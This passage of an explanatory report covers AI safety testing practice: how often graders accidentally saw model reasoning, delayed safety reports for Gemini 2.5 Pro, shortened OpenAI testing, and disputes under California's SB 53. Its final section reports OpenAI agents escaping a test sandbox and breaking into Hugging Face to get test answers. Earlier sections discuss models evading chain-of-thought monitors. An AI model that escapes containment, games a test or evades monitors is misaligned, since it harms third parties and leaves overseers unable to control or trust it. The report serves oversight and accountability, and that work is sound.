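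Redwood estimated about a 3% chance that the mistake had suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or similar warning signs. Even if it had, Redwood expected the model's reasoning to reveal most attempts to do something harmful. The larger problem would be that researchers never learned the model had such goals, and that later models trained on its outputs might inherit them.

OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons, which may well be good. If staff or monitoring programs had checked enough trajectories, they would probably have noticed a model that mentioned dangerous goals in one of every thousand. OpenAI also left out a simple number that Redwood wanted, which was how much the reasoning changed the average score compared with the normal variation in scores.

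How convincing this is depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. Redwood found the analysis very reasonable if the missing facts are favorable, but "absolutely not convincing" to a reader who suspects the company of selecting its evidence. Redwood hopes to do more such reviews for AI companies, which gives it some reason to be polite. But it published its doubts as well as its agreement, and OpenAI added answers to the most important questions Redwood had raised.

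### Would 100 samples have caught the error?

In an appendix that it called wild speculation, Redwood guessed that Anthropic's 8% error happened because many groups were building training environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking that all of them hid the reasoning from the graders. Redwood claimed that inspecting 100 random samples of exactly what the graders received would probably have caught the problem.

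If 8% of episodes expose the reasoning, the chance that 100 randomly chosen episodes are all clean is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,200. A random sample of 100 episodes therefore has a more than 99.9% chance of including at least one exposure. For rarer errors, that chance can be much lower.

| Share of episodes exposed | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
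| 8% (Mythos Preview) | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 78% | 199 |
| 0.01% (upper limit for the smaller Opus 4.6 error) | 1% | about 30,000 |

At two minutes per sample, inspecting 100 samples takes a little over three hours, which fits Redwood's estimate that a few person-hours would have been enough. Inspecting 30,000 takes 1,000 hours, so it would be unreasonable to blame Anthropic for failing to find the smaller error by hand.

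The formula assumes that the inspector draws episodes at random from the whole run. Faulty code usually affects every episode from the same environment, so 100 episodes from a few environments are much less likely to reveal it than 100 from the whole run. If 8% of environments are faulty and the inspector takes ten episodes from each of ten environments, the chance of finding the fault falls to 57%. An inspector who knows where errors are likely or especially harmful can do better than random sampling across the run. If an error affects 0.01% of all episodes, all of them in the last 1% of training, the rate there is 1%, and 299 random samples from that stretch give a 95% chance of finding it.

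The inspector also has to recognize the problem. If they spot only one exposure in ten, the chance of catching the 8% error drops to 55%. If nobody has told them that graders should not see the reasoning, they may notice the exposed reasoning and still approve all 100 samples. Redwood Research made its claim conditional on clear instructions, and the miscommunication over Opus 4 shows that this condition may not be met.

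Before a new set of environments has been used to train a model, the inspector may not have a representative sample. Redwood accepts this, so its claim is effectively that Anthropic could have caught the error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 and kept it out of Mythos Preview's training. Redwood estimated that building a fairly reliable process to catch such errors before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. That is an outsider's guess, but even if the work had taken several times as long, it would have cost little compared with training a frontier model.

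### Changing only the reasoning

Redwood Research suggested an automatic test for errors too rare to find by reading. An engineer changes the reasoning in a finished episode, leaves the actions and final answer as they were, and has the grader score it again. If the grader has no access to the reasoning, the score should not change. A computer can repeat this across tens of thousands of episodes without relying on a person to notice a few stray paragraphs.

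When the grader is ordinary code that always gives the same score to the same input, any change in score proves that the reasoning reached the grader. When the grader is a language model, its scores vary anyway, so the engineer has to score each version repeatedly and look for a difference larger than the usual noise. If scores on a ten-point scale typically vary by one point, about 63 pairs of scores give an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of half a point. Redwood also imagined a grader that mostly ignores the reasoning and changes its score by one point only 1% of the time. Detecting that average shift of 0.01 points would take about 157,000 pairs.

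The result also depends on the edit. Replacing one dull paragraph with another may leave the score unchanged even if the grader received both, while adding a stated intention to cheat is more likely to change it. A simpler check is to put a unique string in the reasoning and search for it in the grader's input. This shows whether the grader had access to the reasoning, even if its scores never changed, but it doesn't measure how much harm the access did.

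None of these checks would catch indirect pressure on a model's reasoning. Rewarding good-looking answers can also change how a model reasons, and models can pick up habits from earlier models' transcripts. Redwood Research thinks either effect may well matter more than the tiny share of training in which OpenAI's graders accidentally saw the reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Claude models write out their reasoning less fully than OpenAI's models do, mainly for reasons other than such accidents. Claude sometimes reasons in the answer itself, which graders are meant to see.

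## Gemini 2.5 Pro and other releases with late or shortened safety testing

Redwood Research could examine the training mistakes at Anthropic and OpenAI because both companies had disclosed them. Outsiders had much less to examine when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025. Google advertised the model as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" but published no safety results with it. It published a short model card 22 days after the release and results on severe dangers, such as help with hacking or biological weapons, 34 days after the release.

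Nobody has shown that the delay hurt anyone, and the results were mostly reassuring when Google published them. But until then, critics could not tell whether Google had skipped tests, rushed them or just been slow to write them up.

### What Google had promised

In July 2023, Google and several other companies told the Biden administration they would publish reports on significant new models more powerful than any already released. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), these reports should cover the safety evaluations the companies had run, except for details too dangerous to disclose.

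At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and 15 other companies promised to assess the risks of frontier models before deploying them, to be open about how they did it, and to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments took part. The quotation is from AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) take the view that Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly fell under the 2023 promise. There is some room for argument because the model did not lead on every benchmark. In Google's own comparison, it beat its rivals on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of reasoning, but scored 63.8% on a coding benchmark where Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 70.3%. Still, Google advertised the model as the leader, so it would have difficulty arguing otherwise, and it does not seem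 to have tried.

Neither promise set a deadline, so Google could publish months later without technically breaking either. But such a delay would defeat the stated purpose of the 2023 reports, which was to help people understand the known capabilities and limits of the systems they use.

### What Google published, and when

| Date in 2025 | Days after release | What Google disclosed |
|---|---|---|
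| March 25 | 0 | The model and its benchmark scores |
| April 2 | 8 | A statement to Fortune that some testing had preceded the release |
| April 16 | 22 | A short model card with no results on severe dangers |
| April 28 | 34 | Results on severe dangers, and the use of unnamed outside testers |
| Late June | About 90 | A longer technical report |
| August 29 | 157 | The names of some outside testers |

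The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) compared the model with Gemini 1.5 Pro on automated tests of safety and tone. Google said it had also tested for severe dangers before release, but gave no results and did not mention outside testers. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the card "meager" and suggested that Google either hadn't finished testing or was holding back the results until the full launch. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) also reported Google's reply that any suggestion of broken commitments was "inaccurate".

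The May 9 version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) includes the missing results. Google's safety framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards, and sets alert thresholds well below them. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the critical levels, but it passed the alert threshold for helping people with serious cyberattacks. Google thought a revision in the next few months might reach the critical level, and said it would test more often and speed up its safeguards. This was a sensible response, but people had been using the model for almost five weeks before they could read about it.

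It is still unclear whether Google had finished its tests for severe dangers by March 25. In its April 2 statement, the company said it had run "development" and "assurance" evaluations before release, but the model card lists both separately from the tests for severe dangers. The April version of the card included the tests for severe dangers among those held "prior to release", while the May version omits those words from the same passage. Google instead wrote there that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. The change may be ordinary editing, but it is also consistent with a launch before all the tests were done. A dated list of test runs would settle the question.

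### The "experimental" label and the lawmakers' letter

On April 3, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the company had already run safety tests and had not published a model card because the release was "experimental". Google planned to use the limited release to collect feedback and improve the model, then publish a card at the production launch.

This argument has some merit. Google replaced the model with a new version in early May, and a company that must write a full report on every trial version may run fewer trials. But days before Doshi spoke, Google had given the model to all of Gemini's free users, hundreds of millions of people, according to TIME. That was not a limited release, and neither promise made an exception for experiments. If the tests were complete, Google could have published two pages of results and the full report later.

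On August 29, the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter from 60 UK lawmakers to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) called the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro "a troubling breach of trust". The lawmakers wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to say who outside the company tests each model and when.

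Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that, as part of its development process, its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI", the British government's AI Security Institute (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Most readers would take this to mean checks before launch, but Google told TIME that it had given the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after March 25. It also named three other testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. The statement, as quoted, gave no timetable for future reports.

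The lawmakers' letter was a little unfair in complaining of a "minimal" card without mentioning the detailed results that Google had added four months earlier. Its complaint about outside testing was stronger. PauseAI argued in a background paper, *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, that Google had violated the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment and explicitly broken its promise to explain governments' involvement. The Seoul text requires companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", so Google was free to involve the institute after launch. The clearest breach was its failure to explain promptly whether governments took part, as it had promised to do. Google did not answer when Fortune asked in April, and it took nearly five more months to confirm the institute's role.

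### Five conditions that look alike from outside

If a company publishes no result for a risk, outsiders cannot tell which of several things happened.

| Condition | Example | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| No test | Google had no dedicated test of whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could greatly speed up AI research | A complete list of tests run, compared with those required |
| A test too short to elicit the behavior | Possibly OpenAI's one-week test of GPT-4o | A longer test of the same version that finds the behavior |
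| A test of an earlier version | Google relied mostly on March tests for the May version of Gemini 2.5 Pro | Identifiers for the version tested and the version released |
| A completed test not reported | Google's card omits outside testers' findings on chemical and biological risks | Dated results, or confirmation from the testers |
| A report published late | Google's first card came 22 days after the model | The two publication dates |

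Anyone can use a web archive to show that a report was late. Proving the other conditions usually requires internal records or a willing source, so critics often argue from what a report omits, which can mislead them. For example, Google's own team did no open-ended expert assessment of chemical risks, but outside testers did cover chemistry. Because the model card reports only internal results, a reader who skimmed them could wrongly conclude that nobody had examined chemical risks.

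Leaving out a test can also be reasonable. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached only about 10–30% of human experts' performance on a research engineering benchmark, and Google inferred that the model was unlikely to speed up AI research dramatically. Google had left out two of the benchmark's seven tasks because they needed internet access, but the inference was still reasonable with scores that low. The same inference would be much weaker for a model that scored close to the experts.

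Google also justified relying on earlier versions by saying that it sets each alert threshold low enough that if one model stays below it, no model developed before the next round of tests should reach the critical level. Suppose the critical level is a score of 80, the threshold is 50, and scores never rise by more than 25 points between rounds. If a model scores 45 today, its successors can't score above 70 before the next tests. The weak point is the assumed limit on how fast scores rise, which is a forecast based on past progress. Google says it also tests after exceptional jumps in capability, but it can only do so if someone notices the jump.

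Google repeated some of the hacking tests on the May version of Gemini 2.5 Pro because the March version had crossed the alert threshold for hacking. The May version solved 22 of 48 challenges, compared with 21 for the March version. Google skipped the other tests for severe dangers. This was a careful use of earlier results, but the method works only for capabilities that grow fairly steadily. It would not have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy, which became much worse in a single update.

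### Shorter testing at OpenAI

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 had already led to a dispute about rushed testing. Three people told The Washington Post that members of the safety team felt pressured to speed through a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet the launch date. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before those tests began, according to the Sun Journal's reprint of the story. The tests took one week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, which quotes one source as saying, "We basically failed at the process." An OpenAI spokesman acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied that the company had cut corners, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*.

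The party invitations are weak evidence, since every company plans its launches. The tests were a release gate only if a bad result could still have changed the launch date, regardless of how long they took.

GPT-4o also received testing outside that week. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes more than 100 outside testers who worked on successive versions from early March to late June. This gave them about two months before the launch, though some of the versions they tested differed from the one OpenAI released. Anything they found in June came too late to affect the launch decision.

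In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test new models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the newspaper's eight sources described less thorough tests with fewer resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 and that one current tester called the new pace "reckless". Borgmann's *OpenAI Prioritizes Speed Over Safety in AI Race*, a summary on a personal website, adds that OpenAI often tested earlier versions of its models. The difference may have been trivial if those versions were nearly finished, but outsiders had no way to compare them with the released models.

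OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. That is plausible and could account for part of the reduction. But it doesn't explain why eight sources, a lot for a story like this, thought the tests had become less thorough.

### When fewer days mean less testing

A company can run some tests faster by using more machines, and the results should be just as good. If a hacking test consists of 300 attempts of two hours each, one machine needs 25 days and 100 machines need six hours.

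Other work has to happen in order. When experts attack a model's safeguards, they find a weakness, engineers fix it, and the experts then look for a way around the fix. If each round takes three days, two rounds fit in a week and fourteen fit in six weeks. Hiring more experts makes each round broader but doesn't add rounds. People also need time before the launch to read the results and argue about them, and automation does little to shorten that time.

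Comparing GPT-4's six months of testing with the few days given to later models probably exaggerates how much thoroughness was lost, because OpenAI could reuse tests and tools it had already built. A company that wants to show its testing is still thorough could publish the number of attempts, the hours of expert work, and whether scores were still rising when the testers stopped. If a model solves 20% of a set of problems with ten attempts at each, 30% with 50 and 40% with 250, testers who stop at ten will badly underestimate it, however long they spent testing.

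When Anthropic updated its safety framework in October 2024, it disclosed that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late. It also said that it had run some tests without standard techniques that might have slightly improved its models' performance. Anthropic judged that neither lapse posed much risk. The second is more worrying because it can make a model look safer than it is, and it is harder to notice than a missed date.

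### Releases with no report at launch

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said it would publish no safety report because the model was "not a frontier model". OpenAI was right that it wasn't one. GPT-4.1 scored 5.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, against 20.3% for OpenAI's o3, and the promises of 2023 and 2024 covered only frontier models. But OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose tests had found some risks below OpenAI's limits. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that outsiders could not know whether GPT-4.1 exceeded those limits. Developers can reasonably skip some expensive tests for catastrophic risks when a model is behind the frontier, but they should still publish something about its safety, because a weaker model can still flatter users or give dangerous medical advice.

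xAI had also signed the Seoul commitments, yet it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report. TIME wrote on August 29 that there still wasn't one. xAI's model card for Grok 4 carries the date August 20, so either TIME missed it or xAI posted it later than its date suggests. Users had the model for more than a month without a card either way. OpenAI's Deep Research tool, released that February, got its report after 22 days, exactly as long as Google took with its first card. OpenAI, too, said it had tested rigorously before the launch.

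Practice has improved somewhat since then. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.5 Instant in 2026, although it had published none for GPT-4.1. Google appears to have given the AI Security Institute access to Gemini 3 before releasing it, and Google DeepMind (2025) described a wider research partnership with the institute that December. The evidence for the early access is the wording of a parliamentary question, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), about whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same access. The minister declined to say which models the institute receives, citing commercial and security sensitivities, so the public still depends largely on the companies to disclose that access. All these promises were voluntary, but California had a law on safety frameworks by the time OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in 2026.

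## OpenAI's 2026 releases and California's law on safety frameworks

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It lets AI companies keep writing their own safety frameworks, but the state can now fine companies that don't follow theirs.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking this law. In February, it alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards its framework required for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. In September, it alleged that OpenAI had left required risk ratings out of its reports on three later releases. OpenAI says it complied with the law, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled publicly on either allegation.

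### What SB 53 requires

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the law's duties apply only to companies that train such models and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Companies rarely publish how much computing power they used for training, so outsiders may not know whether the law covers a particular model. OpenAI does not appear to have argued that any of the disputed models fell below the threshold.

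The law deals with catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model could do this by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The law would not cover GPT-4o's flattery or Claude Code's forgetfulness.

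| Duty of a large developer | Timing | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Yearly review; material changes published with reasons within 30 days | The public |
| Publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified frontier model | No later than deployment | The public |
| Summarize catastrophic risks from the company's own use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | California's Office of Emergency Services |
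| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The same office, or a suitable authority in urgent cases |

The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies and how it manages risks from internal use. The law lets each company choose its own thresholds and safeguards, and decide when an updated model has changed enough to need a new report.

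A transparency report must summarize the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report. If this rule had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google could not have waited 34 days to publish its results on severe dangers. Companies may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but they normally have to describe what they removed and why.

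The law requires developers to report only a few kinds of incidents. They must report actual catastrophes, as well as loss of control of a model or unauthorized access to its weights if this kills or injures someone. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A developer therefore might not have to report that its model broke into another company's servers.

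SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks when they tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a violation or a serious danger. Large developers must also let them report anonymously within the company. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. An earlier version would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, but lawmakers dropped them from the final text.

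### Did GPT-5.3-Codex need misalignment safeguards?

OpenAI first rated a model High for cybersecurity in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published on February 5, 2026. The company had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but it could not rule this out, so it assumed the model had reached the High level. GPT-5.3-Codex had passed the thresholds on all three hacking evaluations, completing 80% of the scenarios in simulated networks, compared with 53% for its predecessor.

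The rating comes from OpenAI's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). If a model is rated High for cybersecurity, the framework calls for safeguards against misuse, which stop customers from using the model for attacks. It also calls for safeguards against misalignment, which stop the model itself from acting against its developer's wishes, for example by sabotaging research. The dispute is only about the misalignment safeguards. These apply when OpenAI's own staff use the model on a large scale, so the framework would have called for them even if OpenAI had never released the model.

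| Where OpenAI wrote it | Wording |
|---|---|
| Framework, column on safeguards | Requires High-standard safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" |
| Framework, column on risks | Warns that a model could defeat OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" |
| System card, main text | Current monitoring would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks" |
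| System card, note | The framework is "ambiguous", and OpenAI meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability comes with long-range autonomy |

The requirement does not mention long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote, "It doesn't look ambiguous to me" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

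The framework's column on risks lends some support to OpenAI's reading. It gives two reasons to worry about a model with High hacking ability. Attackers might use the model to launch many more attacks, which the misuse safeguards are meant to address. The model might also get past OpenAI's own controls, and the framework mentions autonomy when it describes this second risk. Misalignment safeguards address only the second risk, so it is reasonable to think that OpenAI meant the autonomy condition to apply to them too.

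Other passages in the framework count against OpenAI. A separate table on long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment safeguards report whenever a model is High in any tracked category, and OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology. The table is not conclusive, because it lists only "potential" responses. Stronger evidence comes from a list of arguments that OpenAI could use to show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient, which includes the argument that the model cannot act autonomously. OpenAI was apparently supposed to make that argument in a formal report and have its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, review it. Instead, OpenAI treated the lack of autonomy as a reason not to need the safeguards.

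The text therefore supports the Midas Project's position, though not decisively. If the model really lacked long-range autonomy, the breach would be less alarming than it sounds, because it would mostly be a failure to write down an argument and have it properly reviewed.

OpenAI told Nolan that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in "proxy evaluations" and that internal experts, including the advisory group, had confirmed this. But the company had no robust evaluation or threshold for autonomy, and its system card contains mixed evidence. The security firm Irregular found that GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and running multi-stage attacks, but US government testers saw it still producing new results on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. The Midas Project said that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks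 autonomously.

OpenAI could not rule out that the model had High hacking ability, so it assumed that it did. It also had no reliable way to rule out long-range autonomy, but it assumed the model lacked it. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about hacking, it would have needed the misalignment safeguards under either reading of the framework.

OpenAI also could not easily argue that the safeguards were already in place. Its five months of monitoring internal use suggested that the model was unlikely to act against its developer, but the monitoring system reviewed activity afterward and could not stop harm as it happened.

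The note in the system card also raises the legal question of whether OpenAI was explaining what its rule had always meant or changing it. If it was changing the rule, SB 53 required it to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days; otherwise, it had to disclose nothing more. An honest mistake might not be a complete defense, because the law excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith but has no such exception for failing to follow a framework.

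In February, California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation of OpenAI. The question came up again in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts still doubted whether the company had properly implemented its safeguards.

### The missing risk tiers

On May 28, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations. It is the company's official framework under SB 53 and also summarizes its practices for European regulators. According to OpenAI's announcement (2026), the Preparedness Framework remains "the foundation" of how the company manages severe risks, including practices that go beyond the law.

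The new framework covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It sorts models into tiers, with tier 3 the most dangerous. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that none of the three system cards mentions a tier. The Midas Project considers this at least three violations.

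The framework commits OpenAI to using risk tiers internally, with some discretion, but does not explicitly commit it to publishing them. Forlini describes it as committing OpenAI to give every new model a tier in all four areas, but OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it defined no tiers for manipulation. OpenAI also wrote that it reviews the tiers before accepting a model's remaining risk, which implies that someone inside the company compares each model with them. It promised to document its assessment results in a transparency report and to publish "details of these assessments" in system cards or elsewhere.

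SB 53 may go further, because a transparency report must summarize the results of assessments made under the framework. If OpenAI's assessment of Astra ended with a tier, that tier is arguably the result, and a summary that omits it is incomplete. OpenAI could reply that detailed test scores are more informative to the public than a tier number from one to three.

How much the omission matters depends on the area.

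| Area | Does the new framework define tiers? | Closest ratings in the Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Yes | High and Critical, which closely match tiers 2 and 3 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Yes | High and Critical for biology and chemistry, which also match tiers 2 and 3 |
| Harmful manipulation | No | None |
| Loss of control | Yes, but mostly labeled "exploratory" | None, except for self-improvement |

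The lack of a stated tier hardly matters for hacking, because anyone who compares the two frameworks can work it out. OpenAI rated Astra Critical, and OpenAI's definition of Critical matches tier 3 almost word for word.

The allegation is stronger for loss of control, where no equivalent rating exists. A tier 2 model does expert-level work and can reliably evade detection, including by people or programs monitoring its chain of thought. OpenAI disclosed in its safety overview of Astra that models of this class could evade such monitors, although mostly in tests that told them to try. It also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. OpenAI took these findings seriously, and they are directly relevant to Astra's tier, but it did not publish a tier based on them.

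OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. It also repeated that the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach, while the newer document explained how its practices met regulatory requirements. This is a fair answer for hacking and biology, where the two sets of ratings match, but it does not explain why OpenAI published no overall conclusion about loss of control, a danger the company had been warning about.

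### What public documents can prove

In February, the Midas Project could make its case from OpenAI's own publications alone. The company had disclosed that its monitoring fell short, and the dispute was over what a sentence in its framework required. The September evidence is weaker because it is only that the system cards don't state a tier, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI assigned one. Its staff may have recorded tiers for all three models in internal reports, in which case OpenAI would have followed its framework, even if its public summaries were incomplete.

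By law, the summaries of risks from internal use that go to the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from public records requests. OpenAI may have submitted an assessment of loss of control to that office, but this would not replace the public report due at each release. Redaction is not a good explanation either, unless OpenAI disclosed that it had redacted something.

An outsider can therefore check whether a company met a duty to publish by finding the framework in force on the release date and looking for each promised item. A duty to assess is harder to check because the evidence is in internal records, as with Google's tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI should have such records because its Preparedness Framework commits it to documenting the advisory group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can request summaries, subject to some limits.

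The attorney general can demand internal records but may not get them quickly. The California Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena over incidents involving OpenAI's models in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and noted that the state was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law. The state sued in November. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

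The suit is mainly about attacks by OpenAI's models during testing, and its caption cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which closely resembles a violation of SB 53. SB 53 could be relevant to the case because the unfair competition law covers business practices that other laws make illegal. The suit does not show that the state agrees with the Midas Project about GPT-5.3-Codex or the missing tiers.

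### Does binding companies to their own rules make the rules vaguer?

Suppose a law like SB 53 applied to Tarnbrook, the invented company with the pharmacy assistant. If Tarnbrook had promised in its safety framework to run the dosage test on the exact version it ships, releasing Thursday's untested version would clearly break the law. If it had promised "appropriate testing where practicable", a breach would be very hard to prove. Tarnbrook can run the same test under either wording, but the specific promise makes a fine more likely, so its lawyers will recommend the vague one.

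In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher presents the Midas Project's argument that this is already happening. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework for the law. According to Gallagher, this framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic kept its more detailed commitments in a voluntary policy. In February 2026, it dropped that policy's central commitment, to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds.

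OpenAI's two frameworks look similar but differ in how specific their safeguards are. The sentence at the center of the February dispute, in the Preparedness Framework, requires particular safeguards in a particular situation. The Frontier Governance Framework, published less than four months later, has no equivalent sentence and commits OpenAI to "appropriate" safeguards without tying any to a tier. A complaint like February's would be much harder to make under it. The sequence fits Gallagher's argument, but OpenAI also wrote the newer framework to satisfy European rules. It did not withdraw the Preparedness Framework, and misleading statements there about how it manages catastrophic risk would still be illegal.

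Safety frameworks were also vague before the law applied to them. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) published *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* months before SB 53 took effect. Under that framework, OpenAI's leaders can reject the advisory group's recommendations. The company may also lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them, as long as it announces the change and remains more protective than the competitor.

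SB 53 probably made OpenAI more specific about loss of control. The law counts evading human control as a catastrophic risk that companies must address, but the Preparedness Framework has no overall rating for loss of control. OpenAI now has a written scale for it, which made it possible for the Midas Project to complain about a missing tier.

Specific rules can also be bad ones. Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who argues that AI changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards and that SB 53's flexibility may be a strength. In August 2025, xAI adopted a specific rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, saying the rule did not apply to coding models. A later Grok model scored 49%. The numerical limit made xAI's exception obvious in a way that vague wording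 would not have, but it also gave the company a threshold it could aim to land just below.

Gallagher would rather have an independent body write the standards, as in US accounting, where a nonprofit board writes the rules and a federal agency oversees it. This would stop companies from writing rules they cannot break, but no such body exists for AI. Larger fines might make companies follow their rules more carefully, but would also give them more reason to keep those rules vague. Even if a court counted each of the three releases as one violation, OpenAI, which Gallagher reports was valued at $730 billion, would owe at most $3 million under the current law.

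In August 2026, after its models had escaped from testing and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI urged California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had originally opposed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted the law to require more than reporting.

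## Staff warnings and test-environment incidents at OpenAI in 2026

The hack that led OpenAI to ask for a stronger law happened in July 2026, while the company was testing how well two of its models could hack, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that only its staff could use. Agents running on these models got out of their sandbox, an environment isolated from the internet. Without being told to, they broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test.

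A release gate cannot prevent damage during testing, because testing happens before anyone proposes a release. OpenAI depended on the sandbox to contain the model and, if the sandbox failed, on someone noticing and having the authority to stop the test.

### Warnings by email

Months before the attack, two employees warned top executives by email that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. The New York Times, which saw the messages, reported this on September 29, and Business Standard also ran the article as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

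The executives had some reason to hurry, since a company learns how dangerous a model is by testing it. But better monitoring probably wouldn't have required a long delay, because OpenAI already had much of what it needed. In its technical report on the attack, OpenAI concluded that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the agents' behavior as unsafe.

OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test to measure what the models could really do. That makes sense for safeguards that make a model refuse, because a model that refuses every hacking task scores zero, but a monitor that only alerts staff needn't affect the score.

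According to a Chinese summary by 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, employees told the Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not deeply involved. Outside researchers had also found bugs that exposed staff messages, internal code and users' chats, and said OpenAI at first disregarded them.

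OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for concerns and acts immediately on bugs that researchers report. He also acknowledged that the company needed to improve faster. The two accounts of the bug reports contradict each other. The dates when OpenAI received each report and fixed each bug would show which account is correct.

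### From messages to an attack

Most of the events before July became public only in late August or September. The dates for the wiki below come from a timeline in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 24 | Agents start posting on a dormant German wiki |
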